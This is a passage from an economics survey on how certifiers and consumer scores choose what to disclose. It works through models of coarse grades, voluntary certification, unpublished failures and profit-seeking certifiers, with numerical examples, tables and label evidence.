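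The score gives a purchase made t years ago a weight of e^(−φt), where φ is the rate at which the weight decays. Firms see only the score, which also contains random recording errors. In *Ratings-Based Price Discrimination*, an early draft of the article, Bonatti and Cisternas (2017) prove that at one value of φ, called φ*, firms learn exactly what they would learn from the whole purchase record. They also prove that firms learn more when φ is slightly below φ*, so that past purchases keep their weight a little longer.

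A longer memory has two opposing effects on the buyer. Each purchase affects prices for longer, which gives the buyer more reason to hide. But a score full of old purchases is a worse guide to what the buyer wants today, so firms react less to each change in it. Near φ* the weaker reaction matters more, and purchases become more informative. As with the lower weight in Frankel and Kartik's model, a small move away from the best use of the data loses almost no information.

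The gain is easiest to calculate in a limiting case where θ wanders without returning to an average. Suppose the buyer discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, and θ varies enough relative to the recording errors that φ* is also 10 per cent. If θ rises by one unit and the price stays the same, the buyer purchases 0.72 more units, compared with 1 more in a single encounter. Holding back in this way raises the firms' mean squared error 40 per cent above its level with naive buyers, who ignore the effect on later prices. Slowing the rate of forgetting to 9 per cent raises the response to about 0.73 units and lowers the error by 0.7 per cent, which is a small gain over full disclosure, as in Ball's examples.

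Recording errors also discourage hiding, but not by enough to help firms in this example. Doubling the standard deviation of the recording errors raises the firms' error by 84 per cent. The firms' error would have doubled if buyers had not responded by hiding less.

Buyers with a high average willingness to pay gain from the score, because the lower prices it leads to outweigh the harm from price discrimination. Firms respond to weaker demand by charging less, and the average price is between a third and a half of average willingness to pay, compared with exactly half in a single encounter. Naive buyers get no such benefit. *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (Liberty Street Economics, 2022) explains that summarizing their purchases in a score does not protect them either, because a suitable score predicts as well as the full record.

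Buyers do worse if they cannot see their own scores. They then take a high price as a sign that their score is high and prices will stay high. A buyer who expects to purchase little later has less to gain from future discounts, and so less reason to cut back now. Demand becomes less sensitive to price, so firms charge more. Strategic buyers can end up worse off than naive ones.

### Where the gains come from

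| | What limits the receiver's information | What the designer controls | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy report | Bad senders copy good ones | How often the report is wrong | Less distortion |
| Test under secret falsification | Unqualified senders falsify up to the pass mark | Chance of approval for each submitted state | Unqualified senders stop falsifying; qualified senders' falsification helps sort them |
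| Consumer score | Recording errors hide purchases that already reveal less because buyers cut back | How quickly the score forgets | Less distortion, at the price of slightly worse use of the data |

These examples don't involve unequal distortion ability, which causes the information loss in Ball's model. The buyer's purchases would reveal θ if firms could observe them without error. In the falsification model everyone knows the cost of cheating, so the certifier can set a mark that only qualified senders will find worth reaching.

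That knowledge also helps explain why the gains differ so much in size. A bad seller or an unqualified carmaker either cheats or does not, so a well-chosen report or mark can stop a whole group from cheating at once. A buyer who slightly reduces purchases or a borrower who slightly adjusts credit utilisation responds only a little to a change in the score's weights, so the designer gains little from changing them.

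## Voluntary certification: why a coarse grade can inform more than an exact one

Sellers who cannot falsify a test can still decline to take it, so a certifier that relies on volunteers has to consider who will apply. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, study this problem in a model without distortion. Their certifier measures quality perfectly and wants only to minimise the receiver's mean squared error, yet it achieves a lower error by withholding part of what it measures.

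Many real certifiers withhold information. A manufacturer that wants the Energy Star label must have a third party measure its product's energy use, but the label shows only that the figure is below a threshold. Some certifiers report coarsely because it is profitable, but profit is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Nonprofits controlled 209 of the 363 environmental and social labelling schemes that a website tracked in 2009, while for-profit firms controlled only 42.

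### How pooling brings in middling sellers

In the model, each seller knows its own quality q and cannot change it. Applying for a certificate takes time and trouble worth c to the seller, whatever its quality. Each seller wants the receiver's estimate of its quality to be high, so it applies if a certificate would raise that estimate by at least c. This burden stops the market from unravelling to full disclosure.

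Suppose quality is uniform between 0 and 1, applying for certification costs c, and the certifier publishes exact scores. If sellers below x stay away, the receiver values an uncertified seller at their average quality, x/2. A seller at the cutoff x is indifferent between applying, which yields x − c, and staying away, which yields x/2, so x = 2c. At c = 0.4, the cutoff is 0.8 and only the top fifth apply. A seller at 0.7 stays away, because applying would yield 0.3 and staying away yields 0.4.

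A group that covers an interval of width w contains a share w of all sellers, and quality within it has a variance of w²/12. The group therefore adds w³/12 to the receiver's error. Under exact grading, the only such group is the uncertified one, so the error is (2c)³/12, or 2c³/3.

Suppose the certifier reports only whether quality exceeds a pass mark p. Sellers above the mark have an average quality of (1 + p)/2, and those below it have an average of p/2. The difference is ½ for any p, so everyone who can pass applies as long as c is no more than ½. The best mark is ½, which splits sellers evenly and gives an error of 1/48, or about 0.021.

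The seller at 0.7 now applies. A pass raises the receiver's estimate to 0.75, above the seller's true 0.7. Staying uncertified is also less attractive now, because the receiver estimates uncertified sellers at 0.25 instead of 0.4.

Pass-fail grading has a lower error than exact grading when the cost of applying, c, is above about 0.315. Past that point, the error under exact grading, 2c³/3, exceeds the 1/48 under pass-fail grading. At lower costs, enough sellers apply under exact grading to make it more accurate.

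Harbaugh and Rasmusen's *honours* scheme does better than either. The certifier reports a pass for quality between p and h, and the exact score above h. A pass raises the receiver's estimate from p/2 to (p + h)/2, a gain of h/2, so sellers in the pass band are just willing to apply if h = 2c. Setting p = c makes the pass band and the uncertified group equally wide. Each adds c³/12 to the error, for a total of c³/6.

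The table compares the schemes at c = 0.4.

| Scheme | Who applies | Receiver's error | Average application cost per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | Nobody | 0.0833 | 0 |
| Exact grades | Top 20% | 0.0427 | 0.08 |
| Pass-fail at 0.5 | Top 50% | 0.0208 | 0.20 |
| Honours (pass from 0.4, exact from 0.8) | Top 60% | 0.0107 | 0.24 |

In this example, the honours scheme is also more informative than exact grading by Blackwell's criterion, because merging its "pass" and "uncertified" reports gives exact grading. Pass-fail grading doesn't meet that criterion, since a buyer who only wants products above 0.9 would prefer exact grades.

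As with spending on distortion in Ball's model, sellers as a group gain nothing from what they spend on applying. They spend three times as much under the honours scheme as under exact grading, and the certifier in the model does not take this spending into account.

Like Ball's scorer, the certifier has to keep its promise to withhold data. If it published every exact score after sellers had applied for honours, the error would halve to 0.0053. But if sellers expected it to do this, the error would be 0.0427, the same as under exact grading.

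### What holds for other distributions

Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that exact grading is never the best scheme, for any distribution of quality. Whenever some sellers would apply for exact grades, the certifier can reduce the error by adding a narrow pass band just below the quality at which sellers start to apply.

In the uniform example, a pass band from 0.79 to 0.80 moves 1 per cent of sellers out of the uncertified group. The receiver was underestimating each of them by about 0.4, so the error falls by about 0.0016. Giving them all the same grade adds back less than 0.0000001. With other distributions, the certifier may have to include some sellers it used to grade exactly, to make a pass worth the cost. The pass band is still narrow, so pooling them adds little error.

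They also prove that the best scheme is always either pass-fail or honours. Only the lowest pass band needs pooling to attract applicants. A second pass band with a higher average would give sellers more reason to apply than they need, so the certifier could grade some of its members exactly without losing applicants.

When c is close to zero, the best scheme is honours with a very small pass band, and the certifier grades almost everyone exactly. At high costs plain pass-fail can win, as it does when most sellers are near the bottom. Suppose the density of quality falls in a straight line, f(q) = 2 − 2q. With a pass mark at p, a pass raises the receiver's estimate by

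2 / (3(2 − p)).

This rises with p. If participation were not a problem, the best mark would be 0.382, where a pass is worth 0.412. When c is below 0.412, a pass at that mark is worth more than it costs, so the certifier can remove the very best sellers from the pass group and grade them exactly.

At c = 0.5 a pass has to be worth more, so the certifier must raise the pass mark to 2/3, and only one seller in nine passes. The error is 0.031, compared with 0.045 under exact grading and 0.056 with no certificate. If the certifier also graded sellers above 0.9 exactly, the average quality of a plain pass would fall, and a pass would be worth only 0.485. To attract applicants again, the certifier would have to raise the pass mark to 0.711, and the error would rise to about 0.035. Exact grades for the top 1 per cent of sellers would add less information than is lost by leaving more sellers uncertified.

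When most sellers are near the top of the quality range, exact grading can attract nobody. With f(q) = 2q, an exact grade raises the receiver's estimate of the marginal seller by at most 1/3, so no seller applies at c = 0.5. An honours scheme that gives every seller below 0.75 the same pass and grades the rest exactly still attracts everyone, because the receiver would assume that a seller without a certificate has the lowest quality. The scheme's error is 0.018.

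Letter grades can be best when receivers already expect more of some sellers than of others. Under LEED, which certifies buildings, a firm with a poor reputation may find a "Silver" rating worth the trouble, while a firm with a good reputation may apply only if it can get "Gold". Several coarse grades then work as separate pass marks for different groups of sellers.

### What labels show

If certifiers use coarse grades to attract volunteers, they should have less reason to use coarse grades when participation is mandatory. Harbaugh and Rasmusen looked at environmental and social labels in OECD countries. Of the 174 voluntary labels for which they could find grading data, only five gave exact grades or more than a few levels. There were also five mandatory labels, and all of them gave fine or exact grades.

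Chance is unlikely to explain this difference. If mandatory labels were no more likely than voluntary ones to be fine, the probability that all five would be among the ten fine labels is about 1 in 6 million. But that figure treats the labels as independent, and governments may copy one another. Government agencies also run the mandatory labels, while private bodies run most of the voluntary ones, so the difference could reflect who designs a label as much as whether firms must use it.

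Two American energy labels for appliances make a closer comparison. Energy Star is voluntary and shows only that a product meets a standard. EnergyGuide is compulsory for large appliances and gives exact energy use and expected cost. In 2005 Congress told the Federal Trade Commission to consider replacing EnergyGuide's figures with stars, in case consumers found stars easier. The commission ran its own tests and concluded that consumers learned most from exact costs. At least for appliances, that counts against the idea that labels are coarse because buyers cannot handle detail.

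The voluntary labels are coarser than the theory suggests. In the uniform example with c = 0.1, the best scheme grades 80 per cent of sellers exactly. Labels that report only a pass therefore fit the model best if applying is burdensome. This may be the case, since Harbaugh and Rasmusen cite a 2010 survey in which an eco-label application took 4.3 months on average. But certifiers may also choose a pass mark to encourage sellers to improve their products, an effect the model leaves out because it treats quality as fixed.

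Australia's Health Star Rating is a voluntary, fine-grained score that food companies print more often on products that rate well. It runs from half a star to five stars, in half-star steps. *Selective industry adoption of a voluntary front-of-pack nutrition label* (Keaney, Maganja and colleagues, 2024) covers 21,197 products. The rating appeared on 53 per cent of those that scored 3.5 or more but only 24 per cent of those that scored 3 or less. It appeared on 61 per cent of five-star products and 16 per cent of half-star products, according to *Lopsided labelling*, a summary of the same study.

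Better products are more likely to carry the label, as the model predicts, but there is no clear cutoff, so a missing label is only a weak sign of poor quality. By a rough calculation from these figures, two-thirds of unlabelled products score 3 or less, compared with about 55 per cent of all products.

A coarser label might not have done better. A 2023 review, *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, found that uptake of voluntary labels that interpret nutrition for shoppers was below 35 per cent regardless of design. Making a label mandatory seems to matter more. *Voluntary versus mandatory food labels, Australia* (Jones, Maganja and colleagues, 2024) found voluntary health stars on 39 per cent of products in 2023 and a mandatory country-of-origin label on 93 per cent. Australian and New Zealand food ministers now want to make the stars mandatory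 (Mishra, 2026, *Australia, NZ ministers push for mandatory health labels*). PHCC, a New Zealand public health group, expects the deciding vote in 2027.

### Costs, payments and rival certifiers

The model assumes that every seller faces the same cost and that the certifier knows it. If half the sellers in the uniform example can instead apply for free and the other half still face a cost of 0.4, more sellers apply for exact grades. The error under exact grading then falls from 0.043 to 0.018, slightly below the 0.021 under pass-fail. The honours scheme still gives an error of 0.011.

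Honours is more fragile than pass-fail if the certifier misjudges the cost. Under honours at c = 0.4, sellers in the pass band gain exactly what they spend. If the true cost is 0.41, none of them apply, and the error rises to 0.046. Under pass-fail a certificate is worth 0.5, so the same mistake does no harm. A certifier unsure of the cost could start exact grading a little higher, which makes a pass worth more.

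The certifier also cannot make or collect payments that depend on quality. Harbaugh and Rasmusen credit a referee with the point that such payments might help, and in the uniform example the payments remove the need for coarse grades. Suppose the certifier pays each applicant 0.4 minus 0.8 times its measured quality. The worst seller receives 0.4, the best pays 0.4, and the payments balance. After this payment and the cost of applying, a seller of quality q is left with 0.2q. If everyone is expected to apply, the receiver assumes that a seller who doesn't has quality zero, so everyone prefers to apply. The certifier can then publish exact scores, and the receiver makes no errors.

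A certifier that charged its best applicants this much, or pooled them with weaker ones, would be vulnerable to a rival. If a second certifier offers exact grades at the same cost of 0.4, the best sellers in any pass band will switch to it, because they are better than the band's average. When they leave, the value of a pass falls, so the next best switch too, and eventually a pass is not worth having. The market ends up with exact grading and an error of 0.043.

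Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume a single certifier, and argue that one that cares about informing the public would not start this kind of competition. That is plausible for nonprofits but less so for firms that earn fees. But competition between pass-fail certifiers need not be harmful. They cite a model by Lerner and Tirole with a certifier for every possible standard. Each seller chooses the certifier with the hardest standard it can meet, which reveals its exact quality.

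### When receivers know something already

Receivers in the model learn about a seller only from the certificate, whereas diners also hear about restaurants from friends. Harbaugh and To (2018) show in *False Modesty* that such private information can make sellers reluctant to show a coarse certificate, even if showing it is free.

In their example, quality is again uniform, and a receiver gets a favourable private signal about a seller of quality q with probability q. If nobody shows a certificate, the receiver estimates the seller's quality at 2/3 after a favourable signal and 1/3 after an unfavourable one, so the seller can expect an estimate of 1/3 + q/3. Suppose the certificate proves only that quality is at least 0.4, and receivers believe that only a seller who barely qualifies would show it. Showing it then gives an estimate of 0.4, while a qualified seller who doesn't show it can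 expect at least about 0.47, so nobody shows the certificate.

The receivers' suspicion is reasonable, because sellers who barely qualify gain the most from showing a certificate, while better sellers can rely more on what receivers have heard about them. Silence is one equilibrium, but there is another in which all qualified sellers show the certificate.

In this example, silence is an equilibrium for any standard up to 0.5, including the best pass mark from the uniform case. Tougher or finer standards can rule out this equilibrium. A certifier can also publish the results itself, though receivers might then draw the same conclusion from a decision to apply.

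Harbaugh and To's evidence on this comes from academics' use of titles like "Dr" and "Professor". In 26 economics departments in one American state, 29 of 70 lecturers with doctorates at universities without doctoral programmes used a title on their syllabus, compared with 1 of 124 at universities with such programmes. Local custom could explain some of that gap. They also cite a study of restaurants with an A for hygiene, which found that the best were less likely to display the grade.

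### Whether to publish failures

No seller fails Harbaugh and Rasmusen's test, because those who would fail know it and do not apply. Sellers who are unsure of their quality may apply and fail. *Test design under voluntary participation* (Rosar, 2017) studies such sellers when they dislike risk to their reputation. For a large class of preferences, the most informative test has two results and never passes a bad seller. Some good sellers may fail it, which makes failure less damaging.

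The certifier must also decide whether to publish failures. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, consider sellers who can try a second certifier after a rejection, as researchers do with academic journals. Suppose acceptable products are equally likely to be worth 3 or 1. Sellers do not know which they have, and buyers pay the expected value. A demanding certifier passes only products worth 3. An easy one passes both kinds and rejects worthless products. A rejection delays the sale, which costs the seller 10 per cent of the price.

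Suppose rejections stay secret. If every seller goes straight to the easy certifier, its certificate is worth 2. A seller who tries the demanding certifier first can then expect ½ × 3 + ½ × 0.9 × 2 = 2.4, so all sellers try it first. Buyers then infer that a product with the easy certificate was rejected by the demanding certifier, and that certificate is worth only 1. Sellers end up with 1.95 on average, and buyers know the quality of every product.

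If a regulator makes the demanding certifier publish its rejections, trying it first is worth 1.95 to a seller, because buyers will know about a failure. Going straight to the easy certifier is worth 2 if everyone else does so. Sellers could all keep trying the demanding certifier first, but Farhi and colleagues assume that they settle on the outcome that is better for them. All sellers then go to the easy certifier, and the buyers' mean squared error rises from 0 to 1. Each seller gains 0.05 because none has to wait.

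This loss of information depends on how little sellers know about their own quality. In an earlier draft, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2008) assume that some sellers know their quality. Those with good products go to the demanding certifier, which makes the easy certificate less valuable to everyone else. In the example, if more than about a tenth of sellers know their quality, the rest try the demanding certifier first even when it publishes rejections, and buyers remain fully informed.

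Without regulation, certifiers that sellers choose have good reason to keep failures secret, since each seller prefers a certifier that does. Most academic journals, for example, do not list the papers they reject. College entrance exams are different because colleges largely decide which tests count, and the SAT historically reported every attempt. In 2009 the SAT's owner began letting students choose which scores to send. Critics asked whether the owner feared losing students to the ACT, a rival test that already allowed this.

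## A monopolist that certifies for profit: from revealing almost nothing to revealing all the seller knows

Harbaugh and Rasmusen's certifier hides exact scores so that more sellers will apply and buyers will learn more. A certifier that earns its money from fees also wants applicants, but it gains nothing directly from informing buyers. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri 1999) shows that such a monopolist may tell buyers almost nothing and still capture a large share of the gains from trade. The result depends on how the certifier can charge and on what buyers do with the information. Under other assumptions, a monopolist reveals everything the seller knows.

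### The empty certificate

In Lizzeri's model, a seller knows the quality t of the single item it is selling, and two buyers do not. A certifier publicly commits to a flat fee and a disclosure rule. If the seller pays, the certifier learns t at no cost and reports what the rule requires. The buyers see whether the seller paid and what the certifier reported. They then bid against each other, so the price equals the quality they expect.

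Guerra (2001), in *Certification Disclosure and Informational Efficiency*, describes the case where quality t is uniform between 0 and 1. If the certifier reports exact quality for a fee P, sellers apply when t is above 2P, by the same calculation as for the application cost in the previous section. Revenue per seller in the market is therefore P(1 − 2P), which is highest at a fee of 1/4, where the top half of sellers apply and the certifier earns 1/8.

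The certifier earns more with a pass mark. As before, passing raises a seller's price by 1/2 wherever the mark is set, so the certifier can charge a fee of 1/2. Lowering the mark brings in more sellers at that fee.

| What the certificate shows | Fee | Sellers certified | Certifier's revenue per seller | Buyers' mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quality | 1/4 | 50% | 1/8 | 0.010 |
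| Quality is above 1/2 | 1/2 | 50% | 1/4 | 0.021 |
| Quality is above 0 | 1/2 | All | 1/2 | 0.083 |

The certificate in the last row tells buyers nothing, because they already knew that quality was almost certainly above zero, but every seller still buys it. The certifier earns 1/2, which is the average value of the goods on the market, so no other scheme could earn more. Sellers keep an average of 3/8 under exact disclosure and nothing under this certificate.

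Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021) explain this in *Information Validates the Prior*. At any given fee, a less informative test attracts more sellers. The seller who is only just willing to apply is the worst applicant, and a more informative test tends to distinguish that seller from the better ones. The result also holds when sellers know only part of their own quality. The most profitable fee for a certificate that reveals nothing is the average quality of sellers minus the quality of the worst seller.

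Lizzeri's certifier reveals more when some products have negative value to buyers. If quality is uniform between −2 and 1, the average is −0.5 and nobody buys without a certificate. A certificate proving that quality is above zero is worth 1/2, the average quality of the third of sellers who can get it. By charging that amount, the certifier makes all the worthwhile trades possible and keeps the whole gain, which is 1/6 per seller, averaged over all sellers. It would earn at most 1/12 per seller from exact reports.

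### The inference about sellers without a certificate

Sellers pay 1/2 for an empty certificate because buyers assume that a seller without one has quality zero. Every seller buys the certificate, so buyers never encounter an uncertified seller who could prove the assumption wrong.

A missing certificate suggests that a seller has something to hide only if it was the seller who decided not to pay for it. As Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out, a buyer who decides not to pay for a test learns nothing from its absence. Bond rating agencies originally earned their money from investors who bought their publications. According to Guerra, they began charging issuers after the railway company Penn Central defaulted in 1970 and nervous investors stopped renewing loans to other companies. An agency can also draw attention to a missing rating. Corrao (2023), in *Mediation Markets*, notes that Moody's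 publishes the names of issuers that decline to take part in its rating process.

How much the certifier can charge depends on how low a quality buyers can infer when a seller has no certificate. If quality is uniform between 0.6 and 1, an uncertified seller still gets 0.6. A certificate that reveals nothing raises that to the average of 0.8, so it is worth only 0.2.

The certifier also needs buyers and sellers to settle on the equilibrium in which sellers apply. If nobody applies and buyers believe that an applicant would be no better than anyone else, a seller has no reason to pay. The certifier can make that outcome less plausible by reporting exact quality one time in twenty. Good sellers then gain slightly more from applying than bad ones, so buyers have reason to believe the first applicant is better than average. At any fee just below 0.475, all sellers apply, and the certifier gives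 up only about a twentieth of its revenue.

### Competing certifiers

Lizzeri also shows that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Suppose an incumbent sells empty certificates at 1/2 and a rival offers exact reports at 0.1. A seller of quality t keeps t − 0.1 with the rival and nothing with the incumbent, so all but the worst sellers switch. Once buyers update their estimate of the remaining sellers' quality, sellers above 0.2 buy exact reports and the rest go uncertified. The incumbent can win customers back by offering exact reports for less than 0.1, and the rival can then cut its own fee. As the fee approaches zero, almost every seller buys an exact report.

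In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model, competition left buyers less informed because it could not reduce the burden of applying. Here the only cost to sellers is the fee. Competition is therefore more likely to inform buyers when certifiers' profit margins, rather than the burden of applying, keep sellers away.

The argument also assumes that rivals keep to their announced rules. Bouvard and Levy (2018) study certifiers whose concern for their reputation can have bad effects. They find that competition makes those effects less common, but letting sellers hold several certificates at once makes them more common.

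### Fees that depend on the result

The monopolist reveals almost nothing largely because it charges a flat fee. If it could charge a seller of quality t a fee of t, it could report exact quality and still earn 1/2, and sellers would again keep nothing.

Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, prove a general version of this. They compare flat fees with fees that depend on the seller's type or on the certificate it receives. The certifier's maximum profit and the efficiency of trade are the same in each case, but flat fees leave buyers less well informed.

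In the uniform example, a certifier that earns 1/2 with a flat fee must tell buyers nothing about expected quality. It has to collect 1/2 from every seller, so even the worst seller must expect a price of at least 1/2. Buyers' estimates are right on average, so prices average 1/2 across the market, and every seller must therefore expect exactly 1/2. If certificates led to different prices, better sellers would receive the higher prices more often and would expect more than 1/2, so all certificates must lead to the same price.

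When sellers differ in how much they value keeping the good, a certifier that charges a flat fee can still reveal some information. Suppose half of all goods are worth 1 to buyers and half are worth 4, and the owner of a good worth 4 would rather keep it than sell for less than 2. A certifier whose fees depend on the certificate can reveal quality, charge 2 for the better certificate and nothing for the other, and earn 1 per good on average.

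The certifier can earn 1 with a flat fee by giving the better certificate to every good worth 4 and to half of those worth 1. Two-thirds of the goods with that certificate are worth 4, so they sell for 3. The seller of a good worth 4 keeps 2 after the fee. The seller of a good worth 1 gets 3 half the time and 1 otherwise, and so keeps 1 on average after the fee. Everyone earns as much as before and every good is still sold, but the buyers' error is 1.5 instead of zero, compared with 2.25 if there were no certificates.

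After the financial crisis of 2007–09, regulators worried that rating agencies would inflate ratings if they were paid more for better ones. The Cuomo reform and the Franken amendment to the Dodd-Frank Act therefore proposed flat fees paid in advance, although Congress removed the amendment from the final act. In Pollrich and Strausz's model, such a rule would lead a monopolist to disclose less without reducing its profit. But the model assumes that the certifier keeps its promises, so it leaves out the rating inflation that regulators wanted to prevent.

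### Buyers who dislike risk, and buyers with information of their own

Risk-neutral buyers pay the same for a product whose quality is known to be 0.5 as for one whose quality is uncertain but averages 0.5. Risk-averse buyers pay less for the uncertain product, so information about quality is worth something to the market as a whole. Quesada and Peyrache (2003), in *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission*, find that a monopolist facing risk-averse buyers offers a menu of contracts, fully disclosing the quality of sellers above a threshold and announcing nothing about the rest.

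Suppose buyers pay expected quality minus its variance. In the uniform example, the empty certificate is worth 1/2 − 1/12, or 0.417. The certifier can earn more by offering an exact report for 0.83 alongside an empty certificate for 0.36. Sellers with quality above 0.83 buy the exact report. They keep the amount by which their quality exceeds 0.83, but the certifier's revenue still rises to 0.438.

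Guerra questions Lizzeri's result because real certificates reveal much more than it predicts. Hotel star ratings have four or five levels, and bond ratings have almost 30. Guerra attributes this to buyers having noisy estimates of their own, for example from word of mouth or a company's accounts. If buyers rely on those estimates, they do not treat an uncertified seller as worthless, so the certifier cannot charge for a certificate that reveals nothing.

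Guerra argues that the certifier then does best with several ranked grades. Adding a second grade just below a single pass mark attracts sellers who would otherwise look much worse than they are. A certifier that gives exact reports can also attract more customers by adding a band below the worst seller it certifies, much as in Harbaugh and Rasmusen's honours scheme.

However, buyers who know something may still assume the worst that their information allows. Suppose they know only whether quality is above or below 1/2. They would value an uncertified seller in the upper half at 1/2 and one in the lower half at zero. In both halves, an empty certificate raises the price by 1/4, so every seller pays 1/4 for it. The certifier's revenue is half what it was, but exact reports would earn only 1/16. Guerra's ranking therefore depends on buyers both having information of their own and not assuming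 the worst when a certificate is missing.

### When the seller chooses the quality

An empty certificate is useless if quality depends on what the seller does. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) considers sellers who can produce higher quality at a higher cost. Without a certifier, buyers cannot observe quality, so sellers have no reason to provide any. The certifier can therefore sell certificates only if they inform buyers. Quality and efficiency rise as a result, but quality stays below the level sellers would choose if buyers could observe it themselves.

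McClure (2015), in slides also titled *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, sets out the derivation. As in the earlier example of productive effort, a seller of ability a pays q²/(2a) to produce quality q and chooses q = a if buyers can see quality. Ability is now uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A certifier that reported exact quality for a flat fee would earn at most 1/8.

It can earn more with a fee that rises with quality, but the more it takes from high-quality sellers, the more reason they have to produce less. The best schedule in this example is

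P(q) = q − (2/3)q^(3/2).

After the fee, a seller keeps (2/3)q^(3/2) − q²/(2a), which is highest at q = a². A seller of ability 0.5 therefore produces quality 0.25 instead of 0.5. Average quality is 1/3 instead of 1/2, and the certifier earns 1/6 per seller. In an earlier version of their paper, *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries*, Albano and Lizzeri observe that a single buyer free to design the contract would choose the same quality levels.

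The certifier can get the same result with a flat fee of 1/6, the average of the fees above, if it makes its reports noisy. It sometimes reports exact quality and otherwise issues a blank certificate, for which buyers pay 0.25. The chance of an exact report rises from 1/3 for the lowest quality to 7/9 for the highest. Low-quality sellers gain from a blank certificate, which offsets a fee that is too high for them, while high-quality sellers lose from one, which offsets a fee that is too low.

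Both schemes lead to the same qualities and profit. The buyers' error is zero with exact reports and 0.033 with noisy ones, compared with 0.089 for someone who knew only how quality varied across sellers. As in Pollrich and Strausz's model, a certifier can adjust its disclosure when it cannot adjust its fees.

### When information changes how much people trade

In Lizzeri's basic model, the seller always sells its one item, so information affects only the price. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) studies a good that buyers can buy in any quantity, where the right quantity depends on quality. It shows that a monopolist certifier then gains from revealing everything the seller knows.

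Quality is either high or low, and the seller knows only the probability θ that it is high. In the main example, θ is uniform between 0 and 1. Compared with buying a low-quality good elsewhere, x units are worth −(1 − x)² to the buyer if quality is low and 1 − (2 − x)² if it is high. The buyer's best choice is one unit if quality is low, which is worth 0, and two units if it is high, which are worth 1.

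A buyer who believes that quality is high with probability θ expects x units to be worth

(x − 1)(1 + 2θ − x).

This is highest at x = 1 + θ, where it equals θ². The seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so θ² is also its revenue.

Because θ² curves upward, the market gains when buyers can tell sellers apart. Sellers with θ of 0.2 and 0.8 average 0.34 if buyers know which is which, but only 0.25 if buyers think both have a probability of 0.5, because buyers then take too much from the 0.2 seller and too little from the 0.8 seller.

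#### Selling the same empty certificate at different prices

The certifier can reveal θ without testing anything. It offers an uninformative certificate at every price from 0 to 1 and lets buyers see which price the seller paid. In equilibrium, a seller with probability θ pays θ². Buyers infer θ from the payment and spend θ² on the good. Paying a higher fee would improve the seller's reputation, but its revenue would rise by exactly as much as the fee. Every seller nets zero whatever it pays, so it has no reason to lie.

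The certifier earns the average of θ², which is 1/3. With a single empty certificate that everyone buys, it would earn 1/4. It could raise that 1/4 to 9/32 by charging 3/8, which only the three-quarters of sellers with θ above 1/4 would pay. A certified seller would then receive 25/64 and an uncertified one 1/64, a difference equal to the fee.

The table also shows what the certifier would earn from an exact test of quality. Total surplus is the value of the trade to everyone, including the certifier. In this example, the buyer's mean squared error about quality, counting high as 1 and low as 0, equals the amount by which total surplus falls short of the efficient level of 1/2.

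| Scheme | Certifier's profit | Total surplus | Buyer's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certifier | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| One empty certificate, fee 1/4 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| One empty certificate, fee 3/8 | 0.281 | 0.297 | 0.203 |
| Empty certificates at every fee from 0 to 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Exact test at its most profitable flat fee, 0.41 | 0.220 | 0.417 | 0.083 |
| Exact test, free | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |

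Celik and Strausz first prove that for any menu of certificates, some menu that fully reveals what sellers know is at least as good for the certifier, the buyer and every type of seller. In the proof, they take a group of sellers who all choose the same contract and give each a separate contract that leaves sellers' payoffs unchanged and makes the surplus an upward-curving function of θ. The average surplus across the group is then at least as large as the surplus at the group's average θ, and the certifier collects the difference.

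#### Why the certifier holds back its test

The seller reveals soft information by choosing a contract, and the test provides hard information. By the second theorem, the certifier has a profit-maximising menu that reveals all the soft information but leaves some sellers without a fully revealing test. This holds even though testing costs the certifier nothing and a perfect test for everyone would maximise the surplus.

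Suppose the certifier in the example gives an exact test to a small group of sellers whose probability of good quality is θ. The buyer now takes the right quantity every time, so the surplus from each of these sellers rises from θ² to θ, a gain of θ(1 − θ). But sellers with a higher probability are more likely to do well in the same test, so they could gain by choosing the contract designed for θ. To prevent this, the certifier has to lower the fees of all sellers above θ, who make up a share 1 − θ of the market. The total reduction is 1 − θ for each unit of sellers tested, which exceeds the gain of θ(1 − θ) for every θ below 1.

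Less accurate tests also cost the certifier more than they bring in, so the best menu in this example contains no test. An empty certificate avoids this problem because every seller who buys it at a given price gets the same revenue from it, so better sellers have no advantage over worse ones.

The certifier provides no hard information only in some cases. Celik and Strausz also let revenue be θ^α, where a higher α makes it more important to know quality. If θ is uniformly distributed, the certifier provides no test when α is 2 or less. When α is 3, sellers with θ above 0.75 get an exact test, and sellers below 0.75 get a test that exposes some low-quality goods and passes all other goods. For a seller with θ = 0.3, the test exposes about 36 per cent of low-quality goods, which raises the probability of high quality after a pass to 0.4.

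At α = 3 the certifier earns 0.281, compared with 0.25 if it offered no tests. Total surplus is 0.359, and sellers keep 0.078 of it. As α grows, surplus approaches 0.375, which is 25% below the efficient level. The certifier gives the better tests to sellers with high θ because improving a seller's test means cutting the fees of sellers with higher θ, and there are fewer of those near the top.

Celik and Strausz conclude that regulators should pay more attention to how much certifiers investigate. They suggest minimum standards for tests, but warn that stricter tests could discourage sellers with low θ from applying. Buyers would then gain hard information but might lose some of the soft information.

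#### Why Lizzeri's result still holds

Celik and Strausz's certifier reveals more because it operates in a different market. In Lizzeri's market, revenue equals expected quality, which is linear, so revealing quality neither raises nor lowers the certifier's revenue. A menu of empty certificates at every fee from 0 to 1 would make each seller reveal its quality there too, but the certifier would earn 1/2, the same as from a single empty certificate. If the certifier has to charge one flat fee, only the empty certificate earns that much.

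The menu earns strictly more than the single certificate when revenue curves upward, and also when buyers are risk-averse. In the example where buyers subtract the variance, a menu of fees that they can see would earn 1/2, compared with 0.438 from the two contracts.

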